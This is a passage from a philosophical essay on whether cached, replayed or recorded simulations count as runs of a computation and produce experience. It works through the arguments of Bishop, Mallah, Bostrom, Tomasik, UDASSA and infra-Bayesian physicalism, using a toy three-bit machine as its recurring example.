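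Regehr suspects that something is wrong with the idea of simulating self-aware creatures, and lists six possible explanations. One is that skipped and repeated steps are too small to matter to a large mind, much as quantum effects are too small to matter in daily life. Regehr prefers another, the physicist Max Tegmark's view that every mathematically describable world already exists. On this view, running a simulation only lets us see a world that would exist without it.

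A reader objected that this doesn't tell us whether a particular simulation is self-aware. If someone throws a punch, we want to know whether that punch hurt, not whether punches hurt somewhere in the multiverse. The same objection applies to counting instances, because knowing that a program exists as a mathematical object doesn't tell us how many machines in a room are running it. Another reader had never thought HashLife really simulated Life, because it skips steps.

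### Getting the right answer another way

Skipping steps would matter less if it were impossible in the interesting cases, such as predicting what a person will do. Perhaps any method of predicting this has to go through that person's thoughts. Krumm and Müller (2021) tried to make this idea precise in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, as part of an argument about free will.

Krumm and Müller imagine John, an emotional cook who remembers his late Canadian wife one morning and makes an omelette with maple syrup. The previous evening, scientists scanned John and his flat and started a simulation inside a locked safe. After breakfast the scientists open the safe and find that the simulation predicted his choice correctly. For Krumm and Müller, it matters whether something in the safe corresponded to John's memory of his wife, not whether the simulation finished before he made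 up his mind. They say a process has *computational sourcehood* if attempts to reproduce its outputs can typically succeed only by going through counterparts of all its relevant states, however long that takes.

A universal Turing machine can reproduce the outputs of any other Turing machine if it has a description of that machine. Textbook versions do this by simulating the other machine one step at a time. One conjecture is that every universal machine must do so for a wide variety of programs.

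Stating this exactly requires a definition of simulation. Under the paper's first definition, one machine simulates another if some suitable translation turns the first machine's states, taken in order, into the second machine's states for every input. The first machine can also have extra states in between, which the translation ignores.

The conjecture can't cover every program, because some have obvious shortcuts. For example, a program might search for an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program and stop at once. The definition has a deeper problem with the choice of translation. If it allows any computable translation, then a clock simulates everything, because the translation can read the time and work out the right state by itself. Chalmers's clock and dial exposed this weakness. Limiting the translation to simple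 calculations doesn't help. Even fast translations can use the clock trick, and simple ones couldn't decode the states of a machine that really does simulate step by step but encrypts whatever it isn't working on.

Krumm and Müller end by suggesting that translations should preserve structure, so that similar states of one machine correspond to similar states of the other. They haven't found a precise definition of "similar" and leave the conjecture open.

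They don't discuss caches, but we can apply their definition to the three on the three-bit machine. The cache of single steps passes. The three-step jump fails because no state of the device corresponds to 111 or 011 in the run from 110. Since the definition covers every input, this one entry stops the whole device from counting as a simulation, even though it still calculates in full from some other starting states. The stored whole run passes because the right states occur in the right order from every start. The definition sets no condition on what would happen if someone changed a state along the way. Sourcehood therefore explains what is wrong with a jump but can't replace the intervention test.

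A 2022 blog post, *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?*, describes a similar attempt. Someone who wants to play the original Tetris on a modern laptop can write an emulator for the Soviet computer it ran on. Normally the emulator steps through the old computer's memory states, and so contains the old computation. But if the old program adds the numbers from 1 to n, an emulator can return n(n+1)/2 without adding them up. The author suspects that no general emulator can avoid the original's steps, and calls this hypothesis "every emulator is unsurprising", but hasn't found a definition that works in every case.

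In one of the author's problem cases, a program treats the computation as a logic puzzle and solves it by trial and error. For the three-bit machine, it could try all 512 possible lists of three states after 110 and keep the only one that obeys the rule at every step, finding 111, 011 and 000 together. The whole trace appears in the computer running the program, but the computer never got 011 by applying the rule to 111. It might have checked the last step before the first.

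The author cares about this partly because, if a computer simulates a person seeing a blue sky, we would like to say which step of the program and which processor that experience belongs to. A surprising emulator might make this impossible. HashLife already makes it difficult, because one record can stand for identical patches of cells at many times and places.

### The work that a stored result saves

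A program that reads a result from a cache benefits from earlier work without repeating it. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of such work, *logical depth*. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes Bennett's starting point, that a message is valuable to the extent that it saves its receiver work the sender has already done.

An object's depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from a nearly minimal description. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines depth exactly. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Such a program is a poor explanation of the string because it contains unnecessary assumptions. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow,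 because no program that produces them is much shorter than a list of the results, and a program that contains the list can print it quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the known short programs for them are slow.

Bennett proved that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. It can copy a deep object, but copying hardly changes the depth. Bennett doesn't apply this to counting runs, but it fits the view that a cache hit is not another run. A deep result is evidence that someone once did a long computation, and reading it a thousand times doesn't make it evidence of a thousand computations.

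Bennett also describes "ambitious" objects, which cause a computer to begin a long computation but contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out. A program that nobody has run can be an example. A cache differs because it contains evidence of a computation that has already finished.

A result can take a lot of work to produce and still have little depth. If a program runs for a year and then answers "yes", that answer has almost no depth because a tiny program can print it. A long history doesn't guarantee depth either. In *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), Bennett gives the example of an old rock, which isn't deep if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. The breeder pattern seems similar. It goes through a trillion steps, but HashLife can produce a compressed description of the outcome in under a second. Depth therefore measures how much work was necessary, judging from the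 result alone, rather than how many states a particular machine went through to get it.

### Credit for the first run

A cached answer usually exists because the program once computed it, so one might say that reading it later somehow includes the earlier run. Finney (1997), in *PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, suggested something similar about lookup tables. Finney compared a table to a telephone, as Yudkowsky later did, but added that the table is a channel into the past, to the program that filled it.

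This is more tempting for a cache than for Block's table, whose entries came from a team of programmers. The same machine made the cached entry by applying the same rule to the same state, and would do so again if the entry were missing. Suppose the scientists in John's case run the simulation once and save its prediction, "omelette". If they ask again, the computer reads out the saved answer. That answer still comes from a process that included a counterpart of John's memory of his wife, so the first run explains why it is right.

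But nothing anyone does during the second request can affect the simulated memory, as with McDermott's actors once they had prepared every reply. The simulation ran once, and the second request used its stored result.

HashLife also makes it unclear which calculation should count as a particular creature's run. If two creatures far apart have identical surroundings, and their squares line up with the grid in the same way, the program calculates one future and uses it for both. Gosper notes that an existing record may come from a later simulated time than the square that reuses it. Part of a creature's childhood could therefore come from a record the program made while calculating its old age or another creature's life.

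The number of runs also depends on how much memory the computer has. When memory is short, a program may delete old records. If it needs one again, it has to repeat the calculation, which is a new run of that part of the computation. With more memory, it would have kept the record and reused it. Someone who thinks it matters how often a simulated creature's afternoon occurs has to accept that adding memory could change that number, even though the creature would do and remember exactly the same things.

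## Partial and graded verdicts

A device can be partly a run and partly a replay. A cached program might compute the morning of a simulated day and look up the afternoon. In a driven replay, the controller might force two circuits and let the third run on its own. A series of small changes can lead from a working machine to a playback. If the machine has an experience and the playback has none, it is hard to say where in the series the experience disappears.

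### Deleting what a robot never uses

Bishop uses such a series to argue against the counterfactual condition. He adapts the fading qualia argument, which Chalmers had made in favour of computational theories. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input as the neurons would. If the finished silicon brain had no experience, then the person's experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or faded over many replacements. Chalmers finds a sudden loss implausible. But if it faded, someone halfway through, whom he calls Joe, would sincerely report bright red while experiencing a tepid pink, although his mind was working normally. Chalmers finds that implausible too, so he concludes that the silicon brain would probably have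 the same experience as the original.

Bishop's series starts with a robot whose program copies the organisation of a conscious being. The robot looks at a red square that never moves, and reports its colour again and again. Because the input is always the same, we can know in advance which branch the program will take at every choice. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time, until there are no choices left and the robot goes through a fixed sequence of states. Each robot differs from the one before only in lacking instructions that neither would have carried out. Bishop thinks such a deletion can't change what the robot experiences, so the last robot must see red if the first one did. But under Putnam's mapping, a rock can match any fixed sequence of states, so the rock would see red as well. Bishop concludes that running a program can't be what produces experience.

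Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot, unlike the first, is insensitive to its input. Bishop answers with a robot whose camera is disconnected from its frame store, the memory that holds the current image. The frame store is stuck on a red square, so the robot reports red whatever is in front of it. Its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, and Bishop infers that its experience is the same too. That seems right, but this robot has lost only its connection to the outside world. If someone changed the frame store's numbers to those for a blue square, it would report blue, whereas the clockwork robot would still report red.

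The deletions also don't turn the robot into a rock. Suppose the three-bit machine has a step table with eight entries. The run from 110 to 000 uses three of them, so we can delete the other five one at a time. The trimmed table has no entry for 101, so the machine stops if someone puts it in that state. But if someone changes 111 to 011, the table still leads to 000, as the rule requires, whereas a playback would show 011 next. To turn the trimmed machine into a recording, someone would also have to cut the links by which each state selects its successor.

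### What a partial brain can report

Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* describes a version of Bishop's series that does cut the links. In it, someone replaces the parts of an artificial brain one at a time with dummies that go through a fixed sequence of states whatever signals they receive.

Mallah also quotes Chalmers's reply to Bishop, which is that removing a system's sensitivity to other inputs would gradually destroy its beliefs. The fading qualia argument depends on a person's beliefs staying the same while their experience fades, so it wouldn't apply to such a system. Mallah considers this reply reasonable but incomplete, because someone could put dummies in the visual system and leave the part that forms beliefs about experience untouched. That part would still believe it was seeing red. Opponents of computational theories could also use the reply against Chalmers's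 own fading qualia argument, by saying that silicon chips destroy a person's beliefs while preserving the behaviour.

Mallah's own reply starts with a brain that loses parts without replacement. Someone removes a small piece, then supplies from outside exactly the signals it would have sent to its neighbours. The signals might be right by extraordinary luck or, for an artificial brain, because someone predicted them. The rest of the brain behaves as it would have with the piece still in place. The removals continue until only a few cells are left, and eventually there are none.

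A few cells can't have the whole original experience, and Mallah thinks it implausible that the experience would disappear all at once. So it must become more and more partial. But the remaining brain can't report this, because everything in it happens just as it would have in the whole brain.

Mallah illustrates this with mental arithmetic. An intact brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68 and notes that it didn't need to carry a one. A partial brain that has lost the units column adds 2_ and 4_, gets 6_ and also notes that it didn't need to carry. It believes it has added two-digit numbers, but nothing in it represents 3 plus 5.

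This example undermines an assumption that Mallah identifies in the later paper on implementation, that a person's experience can't have changed if the person can't notice a change. Without it, Bishop's series is no threat. Filling each gap in a partial brain with a dummy leaves the remaining normal part in the same condition as if the gaps were empty. Its experience can therefore be just as partial, and can shrink a little with each replacement.

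Mallah points out that people rarely notice how little detail they see at the edges of their vision. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2024) mentions a more dramatic failure, Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. These patients show that a sincere report of seeing can be badly wrong, though they aren't real-life examples of partial brains, because their brains aren't working normally.

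Computationalists who accept Mallah's reply can no longer use the fading qualia argument to defend the view that silicon brains can be conscious. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious could treat each chip as a dummy and say that Joe's experience had shrunk without his noticing.

The reply also assumes that the remaining parts keep their share of the experience. Mogensen defends a different possibility, *neural holism*, on which activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to a pattern that connects many parts. Suppose surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information with chips. On this view, the whole experience occurs if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and otherwise none of it does, so the surgery couldn't remove only the visual part. Mogensen is discussing silicon, but a computationalist could similarly hold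 that an experience belongs to a whole computation and not to its pieces. The partial brain would then still be wrong about itself, but we couldn't infer that its experience shrank as the brain got smaller.

### Parts, states and experience

A partial brain has fewer working parts than the original, while Bishop's trimmed robot has all its parts but responds correctly in fewer situations. Neither loss is a direct measure of how much experience remains. The three-bit machine shows how much the two losses can differ in size.

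Suppose the technician reads y from a tape of the run from 110, while the circuits compute x and z as usual. At the step out of 111, the tape supplies a 1 for the new y. The rule copies the old x into y, so this value is right for the four of the eight states in which x is 1. The new x and z are right from every state, whereas a full playback, which takes all three values from the tape, is right only from 111.

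The table gives the same count for several devices, at the step out of 111 and at the last step, out of 011:

| Device | Bits computed from the previous state | Right at the step out of 111 | Right at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working machine | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Trimmed step table | 3 of 3 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| y from tape | 2 of 3 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| z from tape | 2 of 3 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
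| Full playback | 0 of 3 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Olympia | 0 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Olympia gets the full score for states although its arm computes nothing, because the idle copies would take over from any wrong state. The trimmed table computes every bit but scores less than half. On Klein's dispositional account, the deleted entries don't matter, so the trimmed machine can still count as running the program from 110.

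The playback's score doubles at the last step only because two states, 000 and 011, both lead to 000. Taking z from the tape gives a worse score than taking y at one step and a better score at the next, although two circuits still work in both cases.

The score also depends on which states we count and how we mark them. The machine can start in 001 or 101 but never enters either from another state. If we leave those two out, the playback scores 1 of 6 at the step out of 111. If we count only 111 and the three states that differ from it by one bit, the device with y on tape scores 3 of 4. If we count all eight states but mark each bit separately instead of requiring the whole state to be right, that device gets 20 of 24 bits and the playback gets 10.

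The choice of score matters even more in larger systems. A hundred separate copies of the three-bit machine, all in state 111, have 300 bits between them. If ten of the copies read y from a tape, the circuits still compute 290 of those bits. Each tape is right in half of the possible situations, so all 300 bits are right in only 1 of 1,024. Scored separately, the bits are right more than 98 per cent of the time. Someone who used the stricter score to measure experience would have to say that fixing the outputs of a few neurons in advance could remove nearly all of a person's experience.

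This score is only an illustration, and none of these philosophers proposes it as a measure. We also don't need it to decide what the half-recorded device computes. The device runs a smaller machine, made up of x and z, that takes y as an input, so we can say that it contains a complete run of part of the original computation but no run of the whole. Fractional verdicts are tempting mainly when the question is about experience, because it is harder to believe that fixing a single bit ends an experience than that it ends a run.

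### Runs that come out right by luck

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers machines that work only some of the time. In one of his examples, each component has a reliable core and a chance device that occasionally disables it, making the component's output random. Suppose several cores are disabled during a run, but by luck their components still give the right outputs, so the machine goes through all the right states. Using Klein's account, Bostrom says we may judge that the machine mimicked the computation without implementing it, because those components' dispositions to follow the rule were switched off. If no core was disabled, the machine did implement the computation, even though one could have been.

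Bostrom then removes the chance devices and makes the components themselves inherently unreliable. An AND gate, for example, might have a 99 per cent probability of giving the right output, whatever its inputs. There is no longer a fact about whether the gate "really worked" on a particular occasion. We can imagine a series of machines with less and less reliable gates, ending with gates that give random outputs, and consider only the runs in which every output happens to be right. The first machine implements the program and the last doesn't. Bostrom thinks there can't be an exact level of unreliability at which the experience disappears. It also can't disappear piece by piece, because every part of the machine is equally unreliable.

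Bostrom suggests that the *quantity* of experience falls instead. A machine in the middle of the series might have 0.85 of an experience, which would feel no different from a whole one. He has already argued that two identical brains in pain contain twice as much pain as one, though neither feels worse than the other. A drop from 1 to 0.85 would be a smaller change of the same kind.

He gives 0.85 only as an example and has no formula for such numbers. The three-bit machine shows why a formula would be hard to find. If each new bit is right 99 per cent of the time, all nine updates in the run from 110 will be right about 91 per cent of the time. But if we used that probability as the quantity of experience, a correct run of a thousand steps would have less than a ten-trillionth of an experience, although the machine worked just as well at each step.

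The reliability of a single update isn't a good measure either. A circuit that tosses a coin is right half the time, but its output doesn't depend on its inputs, so it shouldn't get half the credit. We could instead measure how much the inputs change the chance of a 1. For the AND gate, the chance is 99 per cent when both inputs are 1 and 1 per cent otherwise, a difference of 0.98. For the coin, the difference is zero. This is a better measure of dependence, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to equate it with an amount of experience.

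Mogensen also objects that if the experience keeps exactly the same quality until its quantity reaches zero, a rich and detailed experience seems to vanish suddenly after all. Bostrom could answer with one of Mogensen's own comparisons, in which someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing fades until no sentence is left, but the socks it describes never become paler. An experience might similarly keep its content while whatever carries it fades.

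### Cases with no definite answer

Someone could accept that there is no sharp boundary and still reject fractions. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) starts with a system without a brain that changes by tiny steps into one with a brain. Unless the system is conscious throughout or unconscious throughout, it becomes conscious either at an exact moment or without one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find an exact moment hard to believe, since the changes are gradual and even freezing water goes through intermediate states.

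Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together. A system in the middle of the series might contain an exact fraction of a subject, such as 0.3589, or the number might be *indeterminate*, neither definitely zero nor definitely one. They defend the claim that at least one of these can happen, without choosing between them. They admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system contain 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction, but suggest that in some cases it might be better to give a range, or just the two numbers between which the answer is indeterminate.

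Many people find this inconceivable, because however faint we imagine an experience to be, it still seems to be a whole experience until it is gone. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this test is unfair, because it asks us to imagine the one definite way it feels to be something when there isn't one. This answers the objection, but the positive case still assumes that consciousness changes gradually when the processes behind it do. Integrated information theory conflicts with that assumption, because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think this makes the theory less plausible, since a tiny change in structure could then greatly change the number of subjects.

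Even if there is no definite answer to whether a system has experience, there can be one to whether it runs a computation. If a run requires the right next state from all eight states, reading y from a tape definitely fails. But a looser definition can leave some cases unclear. Chalmers requires a system's transitions to be lawful in all or at least most circumstances, and "most" has no exact boundary. A computer that works only between 10 and 30 degrees still runs programs. If the range shrank to a thousandth of a degree, it would be much less clear whether a successful run was more than luck.

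Bostrom also considers indeterminacy, but says we could then introduce fractions to make our concept of a mind more precise. This is like replacing "tall" with a height in centimetres, which works because people agree on how to measure height. For devices between a run and a playback, people would first have to agree whether to count working parts, correct responses or something else.

Mogensen describes another kind of degree, in which a statement about a borderline case can be partly true. For example, it might be 0.7 true that Joe is having his original experience. This differs from Joe having 0.7 of an experience in Bostrom's sense. There is more pain when two people are in pain than when only one is, but the statement "someone is in pain" is no truer.

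### Choosing how much to care

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, denies that there is a hidden fact for these numbers to measure. He holds that only physical activity fundamentally exists, and that calling some of it suffering is partly a decision about what to care about. He compares this to deciding whether a rock on which people put their food is a table, a question that knowing everything about the rock's use would not settle.

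Tomasik would give more weight to a process the more naturally we can interpret it as an algorithm we care about. A wall would get almost none, because finding a mind in it requires an absurdly complicated mapping. Rules that weight observers by description length formalise a related idea. Tomasik thinks this weighting can serve much of the purpose of the counterfactual condition, although he allows that what a system would have done may also affect the judgement. He thinks a brain that formed briefly by chance would matter morally, even if it would have fallen apart under slightly different conditions.

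Natural interpretation excludes walls but not playbacks, since the technician's panel uses the same mapping as the original machine. Someone who wants to give the panel less weight has to care how its states come about, as Tomasik does elsewhere in the essay. He doubts that a giant lookup table is conscious, because "What matters is the journey, not the destination." He is also unsure how much a snapshot of a brain matters, since nothing in it moves.

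Treating weight as a choice explains why people who agree about every part of a machine can still disagree about its moral importance. It is less useful for predicting what an observer will see. For Mallah, those predictions depend on how much weight each computation has, so an observer who could choose the weights freely could make almost any prediction likely. Tomasik limits the choice by asking that things which differ only trivially receive similar concern, but people can disagree about whether a run and a replay differ only trivially.

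### A driven replay and a cached run

On Mallah's account, a full driven replay is like a brain in which dummies have replaced every part, and none of the original experience remains. Bostrom's account of mimicry gives the same result, although luck plays no role here because the controller produces the right states every time by overriding the gates. The relevant reliability is therefore how dependably the gates respond to their inputs, not how dependably the right states appear.

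The technician can approach a full replay gradually in two ways. One is to connect the controller to one circuit at a time, so that the working part of the machine shrinks, as in Mallah's argument. The other is to connect it to all three circuits and slowly turn up the current. At first the gates still set the bits, and by the end the controller does. In between, electrical noise may decide which of them sets each bit. If we can tell which one did so each time, we can count the updates that the gates made. If the noise is part of how the circuits work, we have Bostrom's unreliable gates, and must choose between a fractional quantity and an indeterminate answer.

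Tomasik thinks a replay's weight depends on which of its similarities to the original computation one cares about. Someone who cares about patterns of activity may give it nearly full weight, while someone who cares about one state leading to another will give it little or none.

A cached run fails differently. With the stored jump from 110 to 000, the three-bit machine would skip 111 and 011 but still get a perfect score for its final answers.

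When a simulated creature's afternoon comes from a cache, the missing part is a stretch of time rather than a piece of the machine. The creature still remembers the afternoon, but that memory is no better as evidence than the partial brain's belief about adding two-digit numbers. Its morning and evening are complete. In Bostrom's terms, part of the stream of experience is absent, and the rest isn't reduced in quantity.

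Longer jumps can raise the question of indeterminacy, as in Finney's series of growing tables. HashLife raises it even without an enormous table. It computes some pieces of a creature's state and copies others, so it may be indeterminate whether the creature had an experience at a given moment. Tomasik thinks lookup matters little in processes far from the core of consciousness and may matter more near it. On that view, caching the creature's edge detection would remove almost nothing we care about, but caching its pain might remove most of it.

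A further problem is whether fractions from separate runs can be added together. Suppose a computer runs a creature's day a thousand times and each time reads a different tenth of the day from a cache. It does as much computation as 900 full runs, but no single run is complete. Another computer does 900 full runs and reads the other 100 entirely from a cache. If each computed part of a day produces its share of the experience, the two computers produce the same amount. If an experience depends on computing the whole day, the first computer may produce none.

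## How rules for locating an agent treat recordings

An agent that has to act in a physical world must settle which of the processes around it are its own, because its plans depend on the answer. It can't leave open, as a philosopher can, how much of a simulated creature's day a computer runs when it retrieves half the steps from a cache.

Researchers often model an agent as if it stood outside the world, receiving observations and sending out actions. Kosoy and Appel (2021) call this the Cartesian framework in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They give the example of a towel thrown over the agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. This is a very simple event from the agent's point of view, so the agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever it happens. The hypothesis looks absurd in a physical description of the world, because there one black camera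 image is a complicated event with no special role.

The agent could instead describe the whole world, including itself, in physical terms. To predict what it will see, it would also need a rule that picks out the physical processes that are its own.

### Weight by description length

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rule that gives an experience more weight the shorter the program needed to find it in the world. Finney developed the idea, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later defended it. The rule's name, UDASSA, combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption".

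The universal distribution comes from feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine as its program. Every pattern of bits has some chance of coming out, and that chance is the pattern's weight. A particular program that is L bits long turns up with probability (1/2)^L, so the weight of a pattern x is

m(x) = Σ (1/2)^L(p),

where the sum covers every program p that outputs x. The shortest programs contribute most, since each extra bit halves a program's contribution. The self-selection assumption then tells you to expect experiences with a high weight. *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney's short statement of the theory, applies it to moments of experience too brief to contain a noticeable change.

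The shortest program for a human experience probably has two parts. One simulates a universe from the Big Bang. The other finds a brain at a certain place and time and translates its activity into whatever abstract pattern represents the experience. Finney estimated the length at tens of thousands of bits, compared with billions for the raw neural activity. A program that started from a rock would have to contain the whole pattern, so the rock contributes almost nothing. UDASSA therefore excludes Putnam's rock without the counterfactual condition. It also replaces the question of whether a system is conscious with the question of how much it contributes to the weight of an experience.

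In a 2005 message about Maudlin's paper, Finney wrote that a passive replay and a genuine re-run contribute about equally, because similarly short programs can turn either one into the list of states. Olympia contributes somewhat less, because its rearranged states take a longer program to decode, and the idle copies of Klara make no difference.

Three years later, Finney suggested that a recording might contribute "vastly more" than a brain. The finding program has to specify when to look. Suppose a run lasts one second, while a recording of it stays on a disk for a year. A program can find the recording in any of about 31.5 million seconds. If each of these times takes the same number of bits to specify, there are 31.5 million programs of the same length, and their contributions add up. The recording then has 31.5 million times the weight of the run, equivalent to a saving of about 25 bits.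 But a file may be harder to decode than a working machine. If decoding it takes 25 extra bits, the advantage disappears, and if it takes 100, the run has far more weight.

Finney added the condition that a simple program must be able to infer the same logical relationships from the recording as from the brain. In the same message, he says that Alice would certainly be a zombie if her neurons had never been connected and had fired in the right patterns only by luck, because no simple program could work out the connections. A recording of only the firing also lacks those connections.

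How much a recording contributes therefore depends on which pattern represents the experience. If the pattern contains only states, a recording of the three-bit machine's run from 110 counts as much as the run itself. If the pattern also contains the rule, the recording is incomplete, because it doesn't show what follows the other five states. Specifying that from scratch takes 15 bits, three for each state, which would divide the recording's contribution by 2^15, or 32,768.

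The weight of an answer table has to be derived from UDASSA's formula. The table lacks the states 111 and 011, but the finding program could contain the rule and calculate them. A short rule adds few bits to the program even when the computation is long, and UDASSA doesn't count how long the program takes. An answer table could therefore have nearly as much weight as a run, and so could a cached run that skips the same states. Even a stored program that nobody has ever run could have a large weight, because the finding program can run it.

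Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, had used two computers to raise the underlying problem, one running an AI program and the other copying the first one's state after every operation. Dai wrote that the second computer adds nothing if consciousness is based on computation, but doubles the contribution if consciousness is based on information. UDASSA matches the information view, since extra copies of a pattern give it more weight. Dai later moved away from UDASSA, according to the introduction to two reposted messages, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

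### Whether the world depends on the answer

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, concerns which programs the universe runs. Whether any of them is conscious is a separate question. On episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy explained the idea with an agent that wonders whether it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with the red room as input, and supposes first that the output is "raise the left hand", then that it is "raise the right hand". If a hypothesis about the universe implies a different physical world in each case, the universe is running the agent's program with that input, and the agent should expect to see the room. If the physical world is the same either way, the universe isn't running the program with that input, or at least the agent can't be sure that it is.

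The *bridge transform* makes this test exact. It uses the following ingredients:

- Γ is the set of possible ways for programs to turn out. Each member y assigns an output to every program.
- Φ is the set of possible physical histories of the universe.
- Θ is the agent's hypothesis, which links the two. It is a set of weightings over pairs (y, φ), where y is in Γ and φ is in Φ. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to this use of a whole set where ordinary probability theory uses one distribution. The weights may add up to less than 1.

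The transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. This is the set of ways for programs to turn out that the physical facts leave open. A weighting θ over triples (y, α, φ) belongs to Br(Θ), the transform of Θ, if it meets two conditions. First, y must belong to α wherever θ gives any weight, since the physical facts can't rule out the truth. Second, for every function s from Γ to Γ,

pr(χ · (s × id)∗ θ) ∈ Θ.

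Here (s × id)∗ replaces y with s(y) and leaves α and φ unchanged, χ discards the triples in which s(y) is outside α, and pr drops α. This means that if α contains another outcome, the hypothesis must allow that outcome together with the same physical history. A program counts as run when every member of α gives it the same output.

Suppose a program computes z after one step of the three-bit machine from 110. The correct output is 1, but the agent doesn't know this. One hypothesis is that a lamp lights up if and only if the output is 1, so it allows the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). When the lamp is on, α can't contain both 0 and 1, because replacing 1 with 0 would give the pair (0, on), which the hypothesis doesn't allow. So α contains only 1, and the universe runs the program. Another hypothesis is that a technician switches on the lamp regardless of the output. This allows both (0, on) and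 (1, on), so α can contain both outputs, and the program may not be running.

In an intermediate case, the lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel proved that the highest probability the agent can assign to the program not running is 1 minus the difference between the two distributions, here 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This number concerns whether the program runs at all, unlike Bostrom's 0.85 of an experience.

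The test gives a strange result when the agent already knows the program's output. If the agent's hypothesis allows only the output 1, then α can contain only 1, even if nothing in the world is related to the program. In a comment on the post, Kosoy accepts that the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" is always yes. Whether a program is running then seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the question may still have an objective answer, because an agent that has learned the output is part of the physical world, and its knowledge is a physical fact that depends on that output.

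### Stored outputs under the bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel don't say whether recordings or tables count as instances of a computation, but the definition implies an answer. Suppose a technician works out the value of z and writes it on a card. If the output had been 0, the card would have 0 on it, so the card passes the test as well as the circuit does. The definition sets no condition on how the physical world comes to depend on the output.

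In *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Ogren (2025) says that the universe runs the calculation 7 × 9 if anyone ever enters it into a working calculator, does it mentally, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The grid doesn't go through the steps of multiplication, but the number of objects in it depends on the answer.

To apply the definition to the three-bit machine, we can treat its states after one, two and three steps from 110 as the outputs of three separate programs. A working machine depends on all three outputs, so it runs all three programs. A playback of a recording copied from that machine also depends on them, through the recording, so it counts as running the programs even though it fails the intervention test. A playback would not count if its recording came from coin tosses that happened to match, because the lamps would then be the same whatever the outputs were.

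Reading the answer table's entry for 110 depends only on the third output. If someone filled in the table by running the machine, the universe ran the first two programs at that time. But if someone found the final state by a correct shortcut, nothing in the universe has to depend on the states in between, and only the third program counts as run. The same is true of a cache that jumps from 110 to 000.

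None of these devices adds an instance to an earlier run, because the test applies to the whole history of the universe and does not count instances. In the interview, Kosoy defends this with a case like Aaronson's majority vote. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of a program, but this is less clear if they are side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice. Kosoy concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies. This removes the difficulty about a creature whose afternoon occurs more or less often depending on how much memory a computer has. It also means that running a painful day a thousand times is no worse than running it once, unless the runs differ.

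Agents in Kosoy and Appel's theory ignore certain simulations of themselves. If someone wrote false memories of a week into a copy of the agent's program and started it, the agent would take no responsibility for what the copy did. Otherwise the agent could never trust its memory enough to learn from it. A memory counts as real if the universe also ran the program at every earlier point in the remembered history.

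Under this condition, a cached run can count as running a program on inputs that no computer processed step by step. Suppose a computer jumps correctly from a creature's state at lunch to its state that evening, which includes memories of what the creature chose in between. If the program's outputs for that afternoon had been different, a correct jump would have produced different memories. The evening's memories therefore depend on the afternoon's outputs, so the universe ran the program on the afternoon's inputs. Memories that a forger invented would fail the condition, because they would be the same whatever the program's outputs would have been.

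In the original theory, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal something that depends on the program's output. As a result, the agent can never prefer a universe in which fewer programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle* and consider it odd, since people can easily imagine lives that are worse than nothing. Ogren removes the restriction by starting only from the members of the bridge transform in which α is as large as possible. An agent can then conclude that the luckily scratched film runs no program. But a stored output still passes the test for running a program, because Ogren's change doesn't affect what counts as depending on an output.

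### Matching causes

In a 1999 passage that Finney quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a playback of a conscious Turing machine's tape, states and actions would be conscious, and answered that it probably would not, "because there's no causality". A third rule makes causality a requirement, counting a process as the agent only if its parts affect one another in the same way as the agent's parts do.

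*Defining causal isomorphism*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, asks what such a rule should require. The goal is a relation between programs A and B which guarantees that if A contains a consciousness, so does B. The author points out that an arbitrary one-to-one mapping between their states isn't enough. In a reversible computation, no two states lead to the same next state, so any such computation can be mapped one-to-one onto a program that only stores the starting state and counts upwards.

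The three-bit machine becomes reversible if it keeps a list of its past states. After two steps from 110, it holds the list 110, 111, 011. A second device holds the starting state 110 and a counter that reads 2. The lists correspond one-to-one with the combinations of starting state and count. Like Chalmers's clock and dial, the second device matches the machine from all eight starting states without applying the rule.

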